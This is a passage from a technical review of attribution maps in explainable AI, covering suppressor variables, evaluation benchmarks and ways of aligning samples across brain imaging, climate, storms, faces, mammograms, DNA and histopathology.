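The second weight is half the size of the first when there is as much independent noise as shared disturbance. If there is nine times as much noise as disturbance, the second weight is only a tenth the size of the first, and few readers would notice it on a map.

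Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to map how strongly each pixel varies together with the classifier's output, in place of the weights. For an output $\hat{s} = w^{\mathsf T}x$, this pattern is proportional to

$$\operatorname{cov}(x, \hat{s}) = \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ contains the covariances between pixels. In the example the output equals $s$, which varies with pixel 1 and is unrelated to pixel 2, so the pattern is (1, 0). It stays at zero for pixel 2 when that pixel has noise of its own.

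However, the pattern can give a high score to a pixel that the classifier does not use. If a third pixel also showed the signal but had a weight of zero, its brightness would still rise and fall with the output, so it would get a high score. The pattern is the better choice for a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but an engineer who wants to know what would confuse the classifier should prefer the weights.

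In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the remedy to neural networks. Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the network near one image with a linear model, as LIME does. It then takes similar training images and calculates how each pixel, or group of pixels, varies with the linear model's output. This requires a pixel to represent much the same thing in all those images, and Gjølbye and colleagues note that this assumption of alignment across samples may fail for ordinary photographs. Registration can't remove suppressors, but it makes this correction for them possible.

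Suppressors also complicate the brain benchmark. Let $v$ be the volume of the caudate and $g$ the part of it that other regions predict. The network's target was

$$t = v - g,$$

and $g$ is information about the rest of the brain. Blanking out the caudate leaves only $g$, which the correction has made unrelated to $t$, so accuracy should collapse, as it did. But the collapse only shows that the network needs the caudate. A network that sees the whole brain may still use other regions to estimate $g$ and subtract it, just as the classifier with two pixels subtracts $d$.

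Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, where they say that scores outside the target region may reflect suppressors. They argue that in medicine a map should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable, but it means the benchmark no longer tests only whether a map is faithful to the network. SmoothGrad's maps could be clean even if the network uses the whole brain. If the estimate of $g$ draws on a million voxels, each has a tiny gradient, which could have been lost when the researchers removed everything below the 99th percentile of each map before calculating relevance mass accuracy.

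Suppressors probably don't explain most of LRP's false positives. The researchers removed the most components for the gyrus rectus, where LRP had its lowest false positive rates. Training a network on the target region alone would be a more direct test. If it predicted $t$ as well as one trained on the whole brain, the other regions would add little, and high scores there would be hard to justify.

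### Shapes that stay put and shapes that move

None of this shows whether maps are more accurate when the images are aligned. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, come close to testing it with artificial images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image contains a T or an L made of four square blocks on a noisy background, and the classifier has to tell which it is. In the fixed versions, the T is always near the top left and the L near the bottom right. In the RIGID version, the shape can be anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. The researchers generated 40,000 images for each version and tested sixteen attribution methods.

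Clark and colleagues measured the share of each map's score that fell on the correct pixels, and how far the scores would have to move to match those pixels. Most methods did better on a nonlinear task with fixed shapes than on RIGID, where the shape moves. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two earlier attempts to deal with suppressors in neural networks, also did worse when the shape moved. Clark and colleagues could not make a group map for RIGID because the correct pixels differ in every image.

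Map quality also depended on the type of network. Convolutional networks had the better maps for moving shapes, while fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every position, did relatively better with fixed ones, as one would expect from their design. On smooth, correlated backgrounds, both types labelled more than 99 percent of the RIGID images correctly, yet the quality of their maps differed widely.

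The fixed and moving versions also differ in other ways. To make RIGID learnable on a background of white noise, the researchers raised the weight of the shape in the image to 0.575, compared with 0.03 for the simplest fixed task, which should make the shape easier to highlight. But the moving shapes had blocks 4 pixels wide instead of 8, and both possible positions counted as correct in the fixed T and L tasks, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. Before blurring, 512 of the 4,096 pixels were therefore correct with fixed shapes, and 64 with moving ones. A map with the same score everywhere would put 12.5 percent of its total on the correct pixels in the first case and 1.6 percent in the second.

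The results are therefore only weak evidence that alignment makes individual maps more accurate. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the shapes move, and keep their size, their brightness and the method of counting correct pixels the same in both versions.

The effect of the background is clearer. When neighbouring background pixels had similar brightness, a network could use them to estimate and cancel the noise on the shape, and most maps got worse. The share of the score on the correct pixels fell most noticeably for RIGID, where nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple formula that marks edges in an image and has no access to the network. PatternLocal did much better than other attribution methods on the same kind of images, but Gjølbye and colleagues report that it was no better than edge filters, and sometimes worse.

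### Maps that repeat and maps that are right

An edge filter can score well because the shapes have edges, and so could an attribution method that mostly traces edges, whatever the network has learned. To check, researchers can replace the network's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned in training.

Guided backpropagation is the best-known method whose maps may be aligned without being correct. Researchers adopted it readily at first, but Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that it later "showed severe defects". One defect, which Munroe and colleagues mention, is that its maps depend only weakly on a network's higher layers. This may help explain why its maps agreed with those from LRP's refined rules in the multiple sclerosis example.

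Registration makes this kind of error more convincing. In aligned scans, the ventricle walls and the outline of the brain are in nearly the same place in everybody, so an edge filter would give a sharp group map that follows the anatomy and would be almost identical in a new sample of people.

The edge filter's map would also be identical for every network, which makes agreement between retrained networks a poor way to rank attribution methods. Suppose that the left and right hippocampus show exactly the same signal, $x_1 = x_2 = s$. Any classifier

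$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 \quad \text{with} \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

gives the same output for every person. One training run may end with weights of (1, 0) and the next with (0, 1). An accurate method then produces two maps with nothing in common, while the edge filter produces the same map twice and wins.

Levakov and colleagues, and Cho and Wallraven, found that attribution maps vary between networks of the same design. We can't tell from the maps alone how much of this variation comes from the networks and how much from the attribution method. Ranking methods by repeatability assumes that all of it comes from the method. Comparing maps with a known answer, as Siegel and colleagues did, avoids this assumption, provided that the network has no other source of the same information.

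Averaging the maps of several networks shows the useful regions more completely. In the example, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which fairly describes where the signal is but does not accurately describe either network.

### The verdict depends on the measure

Even with a known answer, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels. Map A highlights 10 of them and nothing else, while map B highlights all 100 and 20 pixels outside. The share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the object is 100 percent for A and 83 percent for B. Overlap, the number of shared pixels divided by the number that either the map or the object covers, is 10 percent for A and 83 percent for B. If the network used only those 10 pixels, A is the better map despite its lower overlap score.

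In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) examined how much such choices matter. They used two sets of artificial images, brain scans with tumours and chest scans of people with COVID-19. From each object's outline they derived four versions of the correct answer: the whole region, its boundary, a box around it, and a single point. They compared each version with maps from four attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, once with the full range of scores and once after reducing each map to its highest-scoring pixels.

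The two procedures often favoured different combinations of method and answer. Karagoz and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. τ was 0.67 for the flat artificial images, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional artificial images and the brain tumours, and −0.17 for the chest scans. On the chest scans, the best-fitting version of the answer depended on the procedure for three of the four attribution methods. Grad-CAM's compact blobs tended to match boxes when the measure was overlap, while grainier maps fitted points or boundaries better.

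The cut-off for "highest-scoring" also mattered. A measure based on the largest distance between map and object changed most with the cut-off, and overlap changed moderately. Whether the single highest score lies inside the object doesn't depend on the cut-off.

The brain benchmark withstands these objections fairly well. Siegel and colleagues tried five cut-offs, and the ranking of methods stayed much the same. They didn't try other versions of the correct answer, and for a volume the choice could matter, because a growing caudate changes the image mainly at its boundary. A boundary mask might therefore change the relevance mass accuracy of a method that favours edges. But LRP's false positives lie more than 2 cm from the region, so redrawing its outline could hardly make them correct.

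## How do other sciences give their samples a common position?

Brain researchers need to align their scans to a template because no two heads naturally share coordinates. Climate researchers can put every map of the globe on the same grid of latitude and longitude. Researchers who work with storms, faces or mammograms have to create a common frame, usually from features that software can find in every image. Geneticists often compute attribution scores on unaligned samples, then align the stretches of DNA that score highest. The choice of method determines what "the same position" means, and therefore which differences between samples an average can show.

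### Climate maps

The grid cell at 20 degrees south and 80 degrees west covers the same patch of the Pacific every day, so geoscientists can average attribution maps over many days without registering them. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) is an early account of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in this field.

*Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (2019) used LRP to study the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a mass of tropical cloud and rain that drifts eastward over several weeks. Meteorologists divide its cycle into phases according to where the cloud is. The network had to recognise the phase from a map of the heat that the Earth radiates into space, which is lower where there is high cloud. The LRP maps of four days in the same phase differed visibly, but the averaged maps showed the oscillation's main structures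 in both winter and summer and largely agreed with an established index of it.

Such averages depend on sorting the days by phase, because a climate grid aligns places but not the weather systems that move across them. An average over the whole cycle would mix cloudy and clear days at every longitude.

Common positions suit questions about places. *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020) trained a network to identify the year of a climate map, then used LRP to find the regions of the globe it relied on. *Spatial Controls of Lower Tropospheric Stability* (2025) goes further by calculating how much each region contributes to a prediction. Its regression model estimates how strongly a layer of warmer air caps the lower atmosphere. The researchers multiplied the model's sensitivity to temperature in each cell by that year's temperature anomaly there.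 Adding these products over all ocean cells gives the model's prediction for the year, and adding them over one region, such as the southeastern Pacific, gives that region's contribution.

The grid has its own distortion because its cells narrow towards the poles. A cell's area is proportional to the cosine of its latitude, so a cell at 60 degrees covers half as much ground as one at the equator. If a model computes the average temperature of the globe, counting every square kilometre equally, its gradient map is still half as bright at 60 degrees as at the equator. Dividing each score by the cosine of the latitude gives a score per unit of area, which is the same everywhere. The cosine corrects for differences in cell area, as the Jacobian determinant corrects for changes in volume when a brain image is warped. Regional totals need no correction, since each cell's score already covers the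 whole cell.

A flat map can also confuse readers by drawing polar cells as large as equatorial ones. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can show attribution maps for weather models on a globe as well as a flat map, with controls for forecast time and height in the atmosphere. Its example uses integrated gradients to explain a humidity forecast for Zurich.

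A common grid also makes it easy to average the weather data themselves, and such an average can be mistaken for an explanation. A feature can become stronger in the data without becoming more important to the network. *XAI4Extremes* (2025) compared temperature anomalies with relevance over time for a network applied to the run-up to extreme weather. The anomalies rose for all three variables it examined and in nearly all regions, but relevance rose only for the temperature at the 200-hectopascal level, about 12 kilometres up.

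### Storms turned to face the same way

Storms rarely form in the same place twice, and the position of the rotation within the storm matters for tornadoes. Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning on Three-Dimensional Multiscale Data for Next-Hour Tornado Prediction*, therefore gave each storm its own coordinates. Their networks estimate the probability that a storm will produce a tornado within the next hour. Software tracks each storm through radar scans taken five minutes apart, cuts out a 48-by-48-kilometre square around its centre, and rotates the square so that the storm moves to the right. It measures heights from the ground instead of from sea level, because storms over high terrain are missing a lot of data near sea level.

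This frame is only as accurate as the estimated direction of motion, and Lagerquist and colleagues describe velocities from a single pair of scans as often noisy. A storm moving at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres between two scans. If the estimated centre shifts sideways by 1.5 kilometres, which is one cell of the coarser of the two radar grids, the direction is wrong by 18 degrees. A point 20 kilometres from the centre is then misplaced by more than 6 kilometres, while the centre stays in the right place. An average in this frame should therefore be sharpest near the middle of the storm.

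They also varied the images' alignment during training by adding copies of each image rotated 15 or 30 degrees in either direction or shifted by three cells. The networks generally performed best with these copies, but training on them doesn't sharpen an average of the networks' maps.

Rotating the images to a common heading also means that compass directions no longer line up from one storm to the next. Suppose the storms' headings have a standard deviation of 40 degrees. With north at the top, a feature that always lies 20 kilometres ahead of the storm scatters by about 14 kilometres along an arc. Rotating the images puts that feature in one place, but a feature that always lies 20 kilometres south of the storm, such as a supply of moist air, then scatters by the same 14 kilometres.

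The networks of Lagerquist and colleagues do receive some compass directions, because their second input is a vertical profile of the surrounding atmosphere. In the average profile for the best tornado predictions, the wind is easterly at the ground and turns southerly, then westerly, with height. The networks therefore get the wind relative to north and the storm relative to its own motion. They aren't given the angle between the two and can only estimate it, perhaps from the winds aloft that steer the storm.

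Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, kept north at the top of every image. Their network forecasts the radar image for the 30 minutes after a tornado forms. For each tornado they cut out one 128-kilometre square centred on the point where it started, and three more shifted at random. They then averaged the centred input squares for the 25 storms with the best forecasts and the 25 with the worst. In the best cases the average wind at middle heights had a northerly and a southerly part, while in the worst cases it was southerly throughout. Rotating each storm to its direction of travel would have blurred that contrast.

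These averages show which storms the network forecasts well, not which pixels it relied on. Erickson and colleagues computed gradient maps to identify those pixels, but only for one storm, and the scores were highest in its core.

### Averages that stay sharp

Both groups built their averages with a method called probability-matched means, which meteorologists devised for rainfall forecasts. It takes the pattern from the plain average and the values from the original images. Suppose four images each show a storm as a row of five cells, with a core of 60 in one cell and 0 in the others. The core is in the second cell in one image, the third in two and the fourth in one. The plain average is (0, 15, 30, 15, 0), so its peak is only half as high as the original cores. The method ranks the five cells by this average and sorts the 20 original values, four of which are 60. The highest-ranked cell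 gets its value from the top fifth of the sorted values, the next cell from the next fifth, and so on. The result is (0, 0, 60, 0, 0).

The result looks like a real storm, but it no longer shows that half the cores were somewhere else. The method is still useful for comparing groups. If all the maps are shifted copies of one pattern, groups get the same peak height however scattered they are, whereas a plain average gives a lower peak to the group with more scatter. The method fails when the positions are so scattered that the plain average has no peak, because noise then determines the ranking and a sharp structure appears in an arbitrary place.

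Researchers have applied the method to the gradient maps of a neural network that predicts tornadoes, in the frame where storms move to the right. Plain averages over 100 storms had looked unrealistic because the storms didn't line up exactly. The sharpened average for the tornadic storms with the highest predicted probabilities was easy to interpret. The probability rose with the strength of the radar echo and the rotation in the storm's core, and fell with the strength of the echo behind the storm. The latter is consistent with what meteorologists already knew, that isolated storms are more likely to produce tornadoes. An edge filter gave very different maps, so the pattern was not just the outline of the storm.

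A sharp average can still merge two kinds of storm. When Lagerquist and colleagues averaged the radar images of the 100 tornadic storms that their network missed most badly, they got one shallow, elongated storm. Looking at the storms one by one, they found that most were either weak storms that soon strengthened or cells embedded in a long line of storms. The embedded cells were more common, and their shape dominated the average.

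### Faces and the proportions of a child

Software can easily find landmarks on a face, such as the eyes and the mouth. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of using them on Adience, a collection of 26,580 everyday photographs of 2,284 people. One version only rotates each face until it is roughly level, while the other uses an affine transformation to bring the facial features close to fixed reference positions.

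The closer alignment mostly gave slightly worse results. GoogleNet, a network the researchers had first trained on ordinary photographs, chose the correct age group out of eight for 57.4 percent of the rotated faces and 56.2 percent of the closely aligned ones. For gender, the figures were 91.6 and 91.0 percent. When GoogleNet started from random weights, the closer alignment gave better results for age, with 54.3 percent correct compared with 53.3 percent for rotation.

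Lapuschkin and colleagues think the reference positions cause the problem because they suit adults. Suppose the reference face has its eyes 50 pixels apart and its mouth 50 pixels below them. An infant's eyes might also be 50 pixels apart, with the mouth only 40 pixels below. The alignment then stretches the infant's face vertically by a quarter, which makes its proportions more like an adult's. The researchers' examples include five children under three whom the network classified correctly after rotation but judged too old after the closer alignment. It put one in the 8 to 13 age group. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

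The networks also depended on the alignment used in training. The researchers tested each network on faces prepared the other way. GoogleNet's accuracy for age fell from 57.4 to 53.6 percent when it had been trained on rotated faces, and from 56.2 to 49.4 percent when it had been trained on closely aligned ones. Training on both versions gave the best result, 58.5 percent, and made the networks about equally accurate on either kind. It also doubled the number of training images, which may account for part of the gain.

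The LRP maps showed that the networks recognised women mainly by the hairline and eyes, and men by the lower half of the face. Lapuschkin and colleagues read this from maps of single faces, where a viewer can find the eyes without a common frame. An average map would need closer alignment than rotation, which makes the eyes level but doesn't put them on the same pixels. Researchers could still train on rotated faces and move only the finished maps to the reference positions. The infants' maps would still be stretched, but the network would have been trained on the real proportions of their faces.

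### Mammograms over the years

A breast has few fixed landmarks, and its shape on a mammogram depends on how the machine compresses it. Radiologists look for change by comparing a woman's new mammogram with her earlier one, so the common frame is a previous image of the same person instead of a template. Thrun, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, tested how networks that predict a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer should align the two images.

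The simplest version that uses two mammograms gives the network both without aligning them. In the "implicit" version, two extra layers combine the features of both and may learn to match them. The third version trains the network to warp the earlier feature maps onto the current ones while it learns to predict risk. The last version uses a separate registration network, MammoRegNet, which matches the images themselves. Its deformation field can move either the earlier image or the feature maps computed from it.

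The table gives the concordance index, as a percentage, for two large collections of mammograms. The index is roughly the probability that, of two women, the one who develops cancer sooner gets the higher predicted risk, so 50 is no better than chance.

| What the network uses | EMBED | CSAW-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Current mammogram only | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Both, no alignment | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| Both, implicit alignment | 70.9 | 67.6 |
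| Both, learned warp of feature maps | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Both, learned warp with smoothness penalty | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Both, registration moves the earlier image | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| Both, registration moves the feature maps | 74.7 | 70.4 |

Adding an earlier mammogram without alignment made the predictions slightly worse. Thrun and colleagues take this as evidence that misalignment does harm. But the network without alignment averages each feature map over all positions before it compares the two mammograms, so a shift between them should matter little. The networks with explicit alignment also receive the time between the two mammograms and a map of the differences between them. Some of these networks' advantage may come from this extra input. Testing a network that subtracts the feature maps without aligning them would show how much.

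The last four rows are easier to compare because all four networks receive the difference map. Registering the images worked at least as well as learning the warp from the features. Applying the same deformation field to the feature maps worked better still, although by only 0.2 points on the second collection. One possible reason is that the layers that compute the features were trained on ordinary mammograms and then kept fixed, so they could not adapt to warped images.

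For anyone reading a map, the quality of the warp matters as much as the prediction. On the EMBED collection, the learned warp folded over in 2.7 percent of positions. A smoothness penalty cut this to 0.04 percent but also lowered the concordance index by 1.6 points. MammoRegNet's warp folded in about 0.001 percent of positions. The learned warp is trained to produce accurate predictions and similar features, neither of which requires matching the same tissue in both images. Where it folds, a high score in the difference map can't be traced to one place in the earlier mammogram.

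Even a smooth warp can remove the change the radiologist is looking for. If a lump has grown from 5 to 10 millimetres, a flexible registration could stretch the old lump to fit the new one, and the difference map would show almost nothing there. The growth would be visible only in the deformation field, as with shrunken brain structures.

### DNA, where alignment comes last

Some samples have nothing to align beforehand. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and helps switch genes on or off. It recognises a motif, a short pattern of letters that can occur almost anywhere in a sequence. If an eight-letter motif is equally likely to start at any position in a 1,000-letter sequence, averaging attribution scores by position across sequences leaves less than 1 percent of the motif's score at any one position.

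*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) describes a way round this. The program starts with an attribution score for every letter. It adds up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence and selects the windows with the largest totals, called seqlets. If two seqlets overlap by more than half, it keeps the higher-scoring one. It then groups the seqlets by the predictions they count for or against, aligns similar ones within each group, and averages them into a motif. Since DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, a motif can appear reversed, with each letter replaced by its partner. Putting such seqlets in the same orientation serves the same purpose as flipping every right eye in a set of retinal photographs.

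Researchers still use this approach. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) ran a later version of the program on up to 10,000 seqlets, then looked up the resulting motifs in JASPAR, a database of known motifs. The database names whatever scores highly, as an atlas does for the brain. The program tended to return longer patterns than the other methods compared, so the researchers trimmed each pattern to its most informative stretch.

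The averaged motif shows which letters matter, but not where the motif lay in each sequence or how far it was from other motifs. If two motifs have an effect only when they are ten letters apart, the program may present them as two separate findings. Researchers can check for this afterwards if they recorded where each seqlet came from.

Aligning samples by their scores can create a false peak, a risk that registration by anatomy mostly avoids. Suppose each sequence has 1,000 scores that are pure noise, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Averaged by position over many sequences, the scores are almost zero everywhere. If a researcher first shifts each sequence to put its highest score in the middle, the average there is about 3.2, and still almost zero elsewhere. Brains, faces and storms are aligned using the image rather than the attribution map, so the alignment doesn't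 line up noise in the scores.

For DNA, researchers can guard against this by computing scores for shuffled sequences, which keep the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters but destroy longer patterns. A real seqlet should have a higher total score than the windows the program finds in the shuffled sequences. Researchers can also compare the letters under the peaks, because noise peaks should fall on unrelated letters, whereas a real motif has nearly the same spelling each time.

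## What can be done when no template fits?

Registration can't match a photograph of a dog's face to one of its back, because the two show different surfaces. No template fits microscope images of tissue either, because the same types of cell recur on every slide but in no fixed arrangement, and a small patch cut from a slide has no up or down. To summarise attribution maps of such images, researchers have to compare something other than pixel positions.

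### Scoring cells instead of positions

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues compared types of cell. They trained one network each for skin, breast and lung cancer to decide whether a 200 × 200 pixel patch showed tumour tissue, and randomly shifted and rotated the patches during training. The high scores in the LRP maps were mainly on cell nuclei and the material around them, which a pathologist can recognise wherever they lie.

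To test the maps, a pathologist marked 8,486 cells in five larger images for each cancer. The researchers averaged the positive scores in a small circle around each cell and measured how well these averages separated cancer cells from everything else. All three networks did clearly better than chance. The skin cancer network did worst because it also gave small positive scores to lymphocytes, immune cells that had moved into the tumour in two of the five images. Without those two images, its area under the curve was 0.94.

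This result supports a claim about a type of cell, which a pixel-by-pixel average of tissue patches could not do. Unlike a map in template space, it doesn't show where in the organ the evidence lies. The test also assumes that a good network uses every cancer cell. A network that labels a patch correctly from its one clearest cancer cell would score badly, even if its map were perfectly accurate. Hägele and colleagues measured only the cells, although they note that the surrounding tissue can matter to a diagnosis.

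Averaging by pixel can still reveal faults in the data. If patches come from random places in the tissue, the average map should be nearly flat, so any pattern in it points to a fault. Hägele and colleagues produced two faults deliberately. In one set of images, the label depended only on the cell at the centre of the patch, and the attribution scores of a network trained without random shifts were concentrated there. Training on random crops spread the scores out and improved the area under the curve for single cells by 5 percent. In the other set, every cancer patch had a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner, in a colour close to that of the stain. The network reached 100 percent accuracy by using the square, which was visible in both the average map and single maps.

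A third fault had no fixed position. When the researchers left dead tissue out of the training data, the network mistook much of it for cancer. They found this by looking at maps of dead tissue, and an average over positions would have hidden it.

### Sorting maps into groups

A different approach is to sort the maps by similarity and look at a few from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced this method, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It shrinks every LRP map to the same small grid, in their case 20 × 20 cells, and links each map to the maps most like it. If $W$ records the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ the number of links that each map has, the method calculates the eigenvalues of

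$$L = D - W.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four maps that form two separate pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

For the older classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, the method found four groups of maps. One showed horses and riders, and another showed hurdles and other parts of a riding event. The other two showed the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Sorting the photographs instead of the maps grouped them by scene and colour, so it didn't isolate the watermark.

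The method also revealed a fault that nobody had noticed when checking the maps by hand. A neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the top and bottom edges of the picture. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating their border pixels, which often added plain strips of blue sky to the aeroplane pictures. Filling the strips in other ways changed the network's output considerably.

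Clustering attribution maps can show that a classifier uses different evidence for different images, which a group map can't. Böhle and colleagues' two patients with opposite regional profiles would be an obvious case for clustering. However, clusters don't measure how much a region contributes on average, and somebody still has to look at each one and decide what its maps have in common.

SpRAy also depends on position more than its success with the watermark suggests. Hinns and Martens argue that a watermark that appears in different places would produce a separate cluster for each place. The two watermark clusters fit this argument, since marks in upright and wide pictures can fall in different cells once the maps have the same shape.

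Suppose each map is blank except for a score of 1 in the cell with the watermark. The squared distance between two such maps is 0 if the marks are in the same cell and 2 if they are in different cells, whether those cells are neighbours or at opposite corners. A blank map is at a squared distance of 1 from either. A map with a watermark is therefore closer to a blank map than to a map with the watermark in a different cell. A coarser grid helps only if it puts both marks in the same cell.

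Hidden-layer scores can reduce this dependence. Each channel in a deep layer tends to respond to one kind of pattern, such as text. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives the same number wherever the text is. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) clusters hidden-layer scores to label the images that contain a suspicious feature. It then trains a linear classifier to detect the feature in the hidden layer and uses LRP to explain that classifier's output, which shows where the feature lies in each image.

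Anders, Weber and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). ImageNet has too many classes for anyone to inspect all the eigenvalues, so their program ranks the classes by how cleanly each class's maps separate into clusters, and people can start with the most suspicious ones.

The clusters can still miss a shortcut. *This looks more like that* (2021) reports a test in which researchers put a yellow square on some stop signs and used SpRAy to separate the marked images from the others. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect separation, was 0.45 when half of the stop signs had the square and 0.04 when a fifth did. It was 0.91 in a third set-up, but the marked images there were stop signs that the researchers had labelled as speed limits, so the maps could have differed for reasons other than the square.

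The researchers blame the use of a single map per image. Their network compares each image with ten learned examples per class, and each comparison produces a map. When they clustered all ten maps together, the best algorithm in each set-up scored between 0.95 and 1. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and when very few images lacked the shortcut. Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcut.

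### Pooling by part or concept

An atlas names parts by their position. If a vision model can recognise the parts of an object by their appearance, researchers can instead average the scores of everything with the same name. Hinns and Martens do this with a segmentation model that finds whatever parts a user asks for. In their test with watermarked zebra photographs, the average score was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. Researchers could not make this comparison by averaging pixel by pixel when the positions of both the zebra and the watermark vary between photographs.

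They also compared two networks that recognise actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. One was trained only on pictures with typical backgrounds, and the other was also trained on some with unusual backgrounds. The second network gave the person more weight in all three actions, but the person was the most important part in only one of the six combinations of network and action.

When a part is rare, its overall score depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose a watermark scores 0.010 in one image out of five and is absent from the rest. Averaging over only the images that contain it gives 0.010, while counting its absence as zero gives 0.002. The first average describes how strongly the network responds to a watermark, and the second describes how much watermarks matter across the collection. The list of parts also limits what researchers can find. For their main examples, Hinns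 and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts per class and edited its suggestions, so a shortcut missing from the list would have no row of its own.

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, start from parts that people have outlined in a small number of images. To label a new image, their program first finds a similar outlined image, because the matching works well only between images that look alike. It then matches small regions of the two images by their features in several layers of a network. The program named 84 percent of regions correctly on average across 158 categories.

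The program then looks for the smallest sets of regions that preserve at least 90 percent of the classifier's original score when everything else is blurred. It translates each set into part names, such as "head, wing and beak", and selects a short list of these combinations that covers as many images as possible. Each combination is a rule, reported with the share of new images it explains. An average map can't express such a rule, because the head and wing would both appear bright whether the classifier needs both or either one is enough.

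Labelling errors compound in these rules. If each of three parts has an 84 percent chance of being named correctly and the errors are independent, all three names are right only about 60 percent of the time. The same rule may also hold for several classes, as Rathore and Tadepalli point out, so it doesn't explain how the classifier distinguishes two similar birds.

Other methods take their categories from concepts, which are patterns that the network's hidden layers represent, such as stripes or a type of texture. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes ICE, which breaks the last feature maps down into a small number of concepts, each with its own map of coefficients. A concept's contribution to a class is the average of its map multiplied by a weight for that class. If a concept has a coefficient of 4 over a quarter of the image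 and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1, and with a weight of 0.5 it adds 0.5 to the score. It would add the same amount if that quarter were somewhere else in the image. People have to name the concepts afterwards from example images, and two people may choose different names.

Researchers can also ask which concepts a prediction depends on. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines one kind of answer as a smallest set of concepts that guarantees the prediction when left unchanged, and another as a smallest set that can overturn it when changed. The computation needed to check a set grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Twenty concepts that can each be present or absent already have more than a million combinations.

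For brains, these methods would be less precise than a group map in template space, which can have a peak in one part of the hippocampus that no list of parts or concepts distinguishes.

### Letting the network choose the frame

A network can also learn to align its own input. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) introduced a module with a small network that takes an image and predicts a transformation, such as a rotation and a crop. The module applies the transformation and passes the result to the classifier. The module and classifier learn together from class labels alone, so no one has to specify the correct position. *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks* (2016) describes such networks as resolving the misalignment that ordinary networks tolerate.

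If the module brings every bird to the same position, researchers can compute the classifier's attribution maps on the transformed images and average them. Such an average could show which part of a bird matters in photographs that have no template. But these maps omit part of the explanation. Let $h$ be the network that predicts the transformation $\theta = h(x)$, and $g$ the classifier that receives the transformed image, so that $f(x) = g(T_\theta x)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the original image is

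$$\nabla f(x) = T_\theta^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla g(T_\theta x) + \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\mathsf T} \frac{\partial g(T_\theta x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The term with $\nabla g$ is the map from the learned frame, transformed back to the original image. The other term measures how each pixel affects the output by changing the predicted transformation. If the module uses the horizon to level a picture and then crops the horizon out, the horizon gets no score in the learned-frame map.

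The frame may also be inconsistent. *Equivariant Transformer Networks* (2019) points out that rotating an image by some angle need not change the predicted angle by the same amount. An error that varies between images blurs the average, as errors in the estimated heading do for storms, whereas a constant error does no harm because it tilts every bird alike.

The module should also transform the image, not the feature maps inside the network. *The problems with using STNs to align CNN feature maps* (2020) shows that moving feature maps back into position doesn't generally align them. Rotating an image by 90 degrees, for example, turns a vertical edge into a horizontal one, which activates a different channel. Rotating the feature maps back restores the edge's position but leaves it in the wrong channel.

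A more basic problem is that the module learns whatever frame helps the classifier. It could zoom in on a watermark, or turn the images of one class upright and those of another upside down. A difference between the two average maps might then come from the alignment. Aligning DNA by its scores carries a similar risk. A template chosen without the labels better supports a claim about where two classes differ.

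### The smallest warp that changes the label

Registration deforms a scan to match a template. Peters, Lebrat and colleagues (2023), in *DBCE*, deform it until the classifier changes its mind. Their classifier $f$ labels brain scans as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease, and the sign of its output decides the label. For a scan $x$, the program looks for a smooth deformation $T_\Phi$, controlled by a grid of points $\Phi$, that minimises

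$$\operatorname{sign}(f(x))\, f(T_\Phi(x)) + \sum_{q=1}^{3} \lambda_q R_q(\Phi).$$

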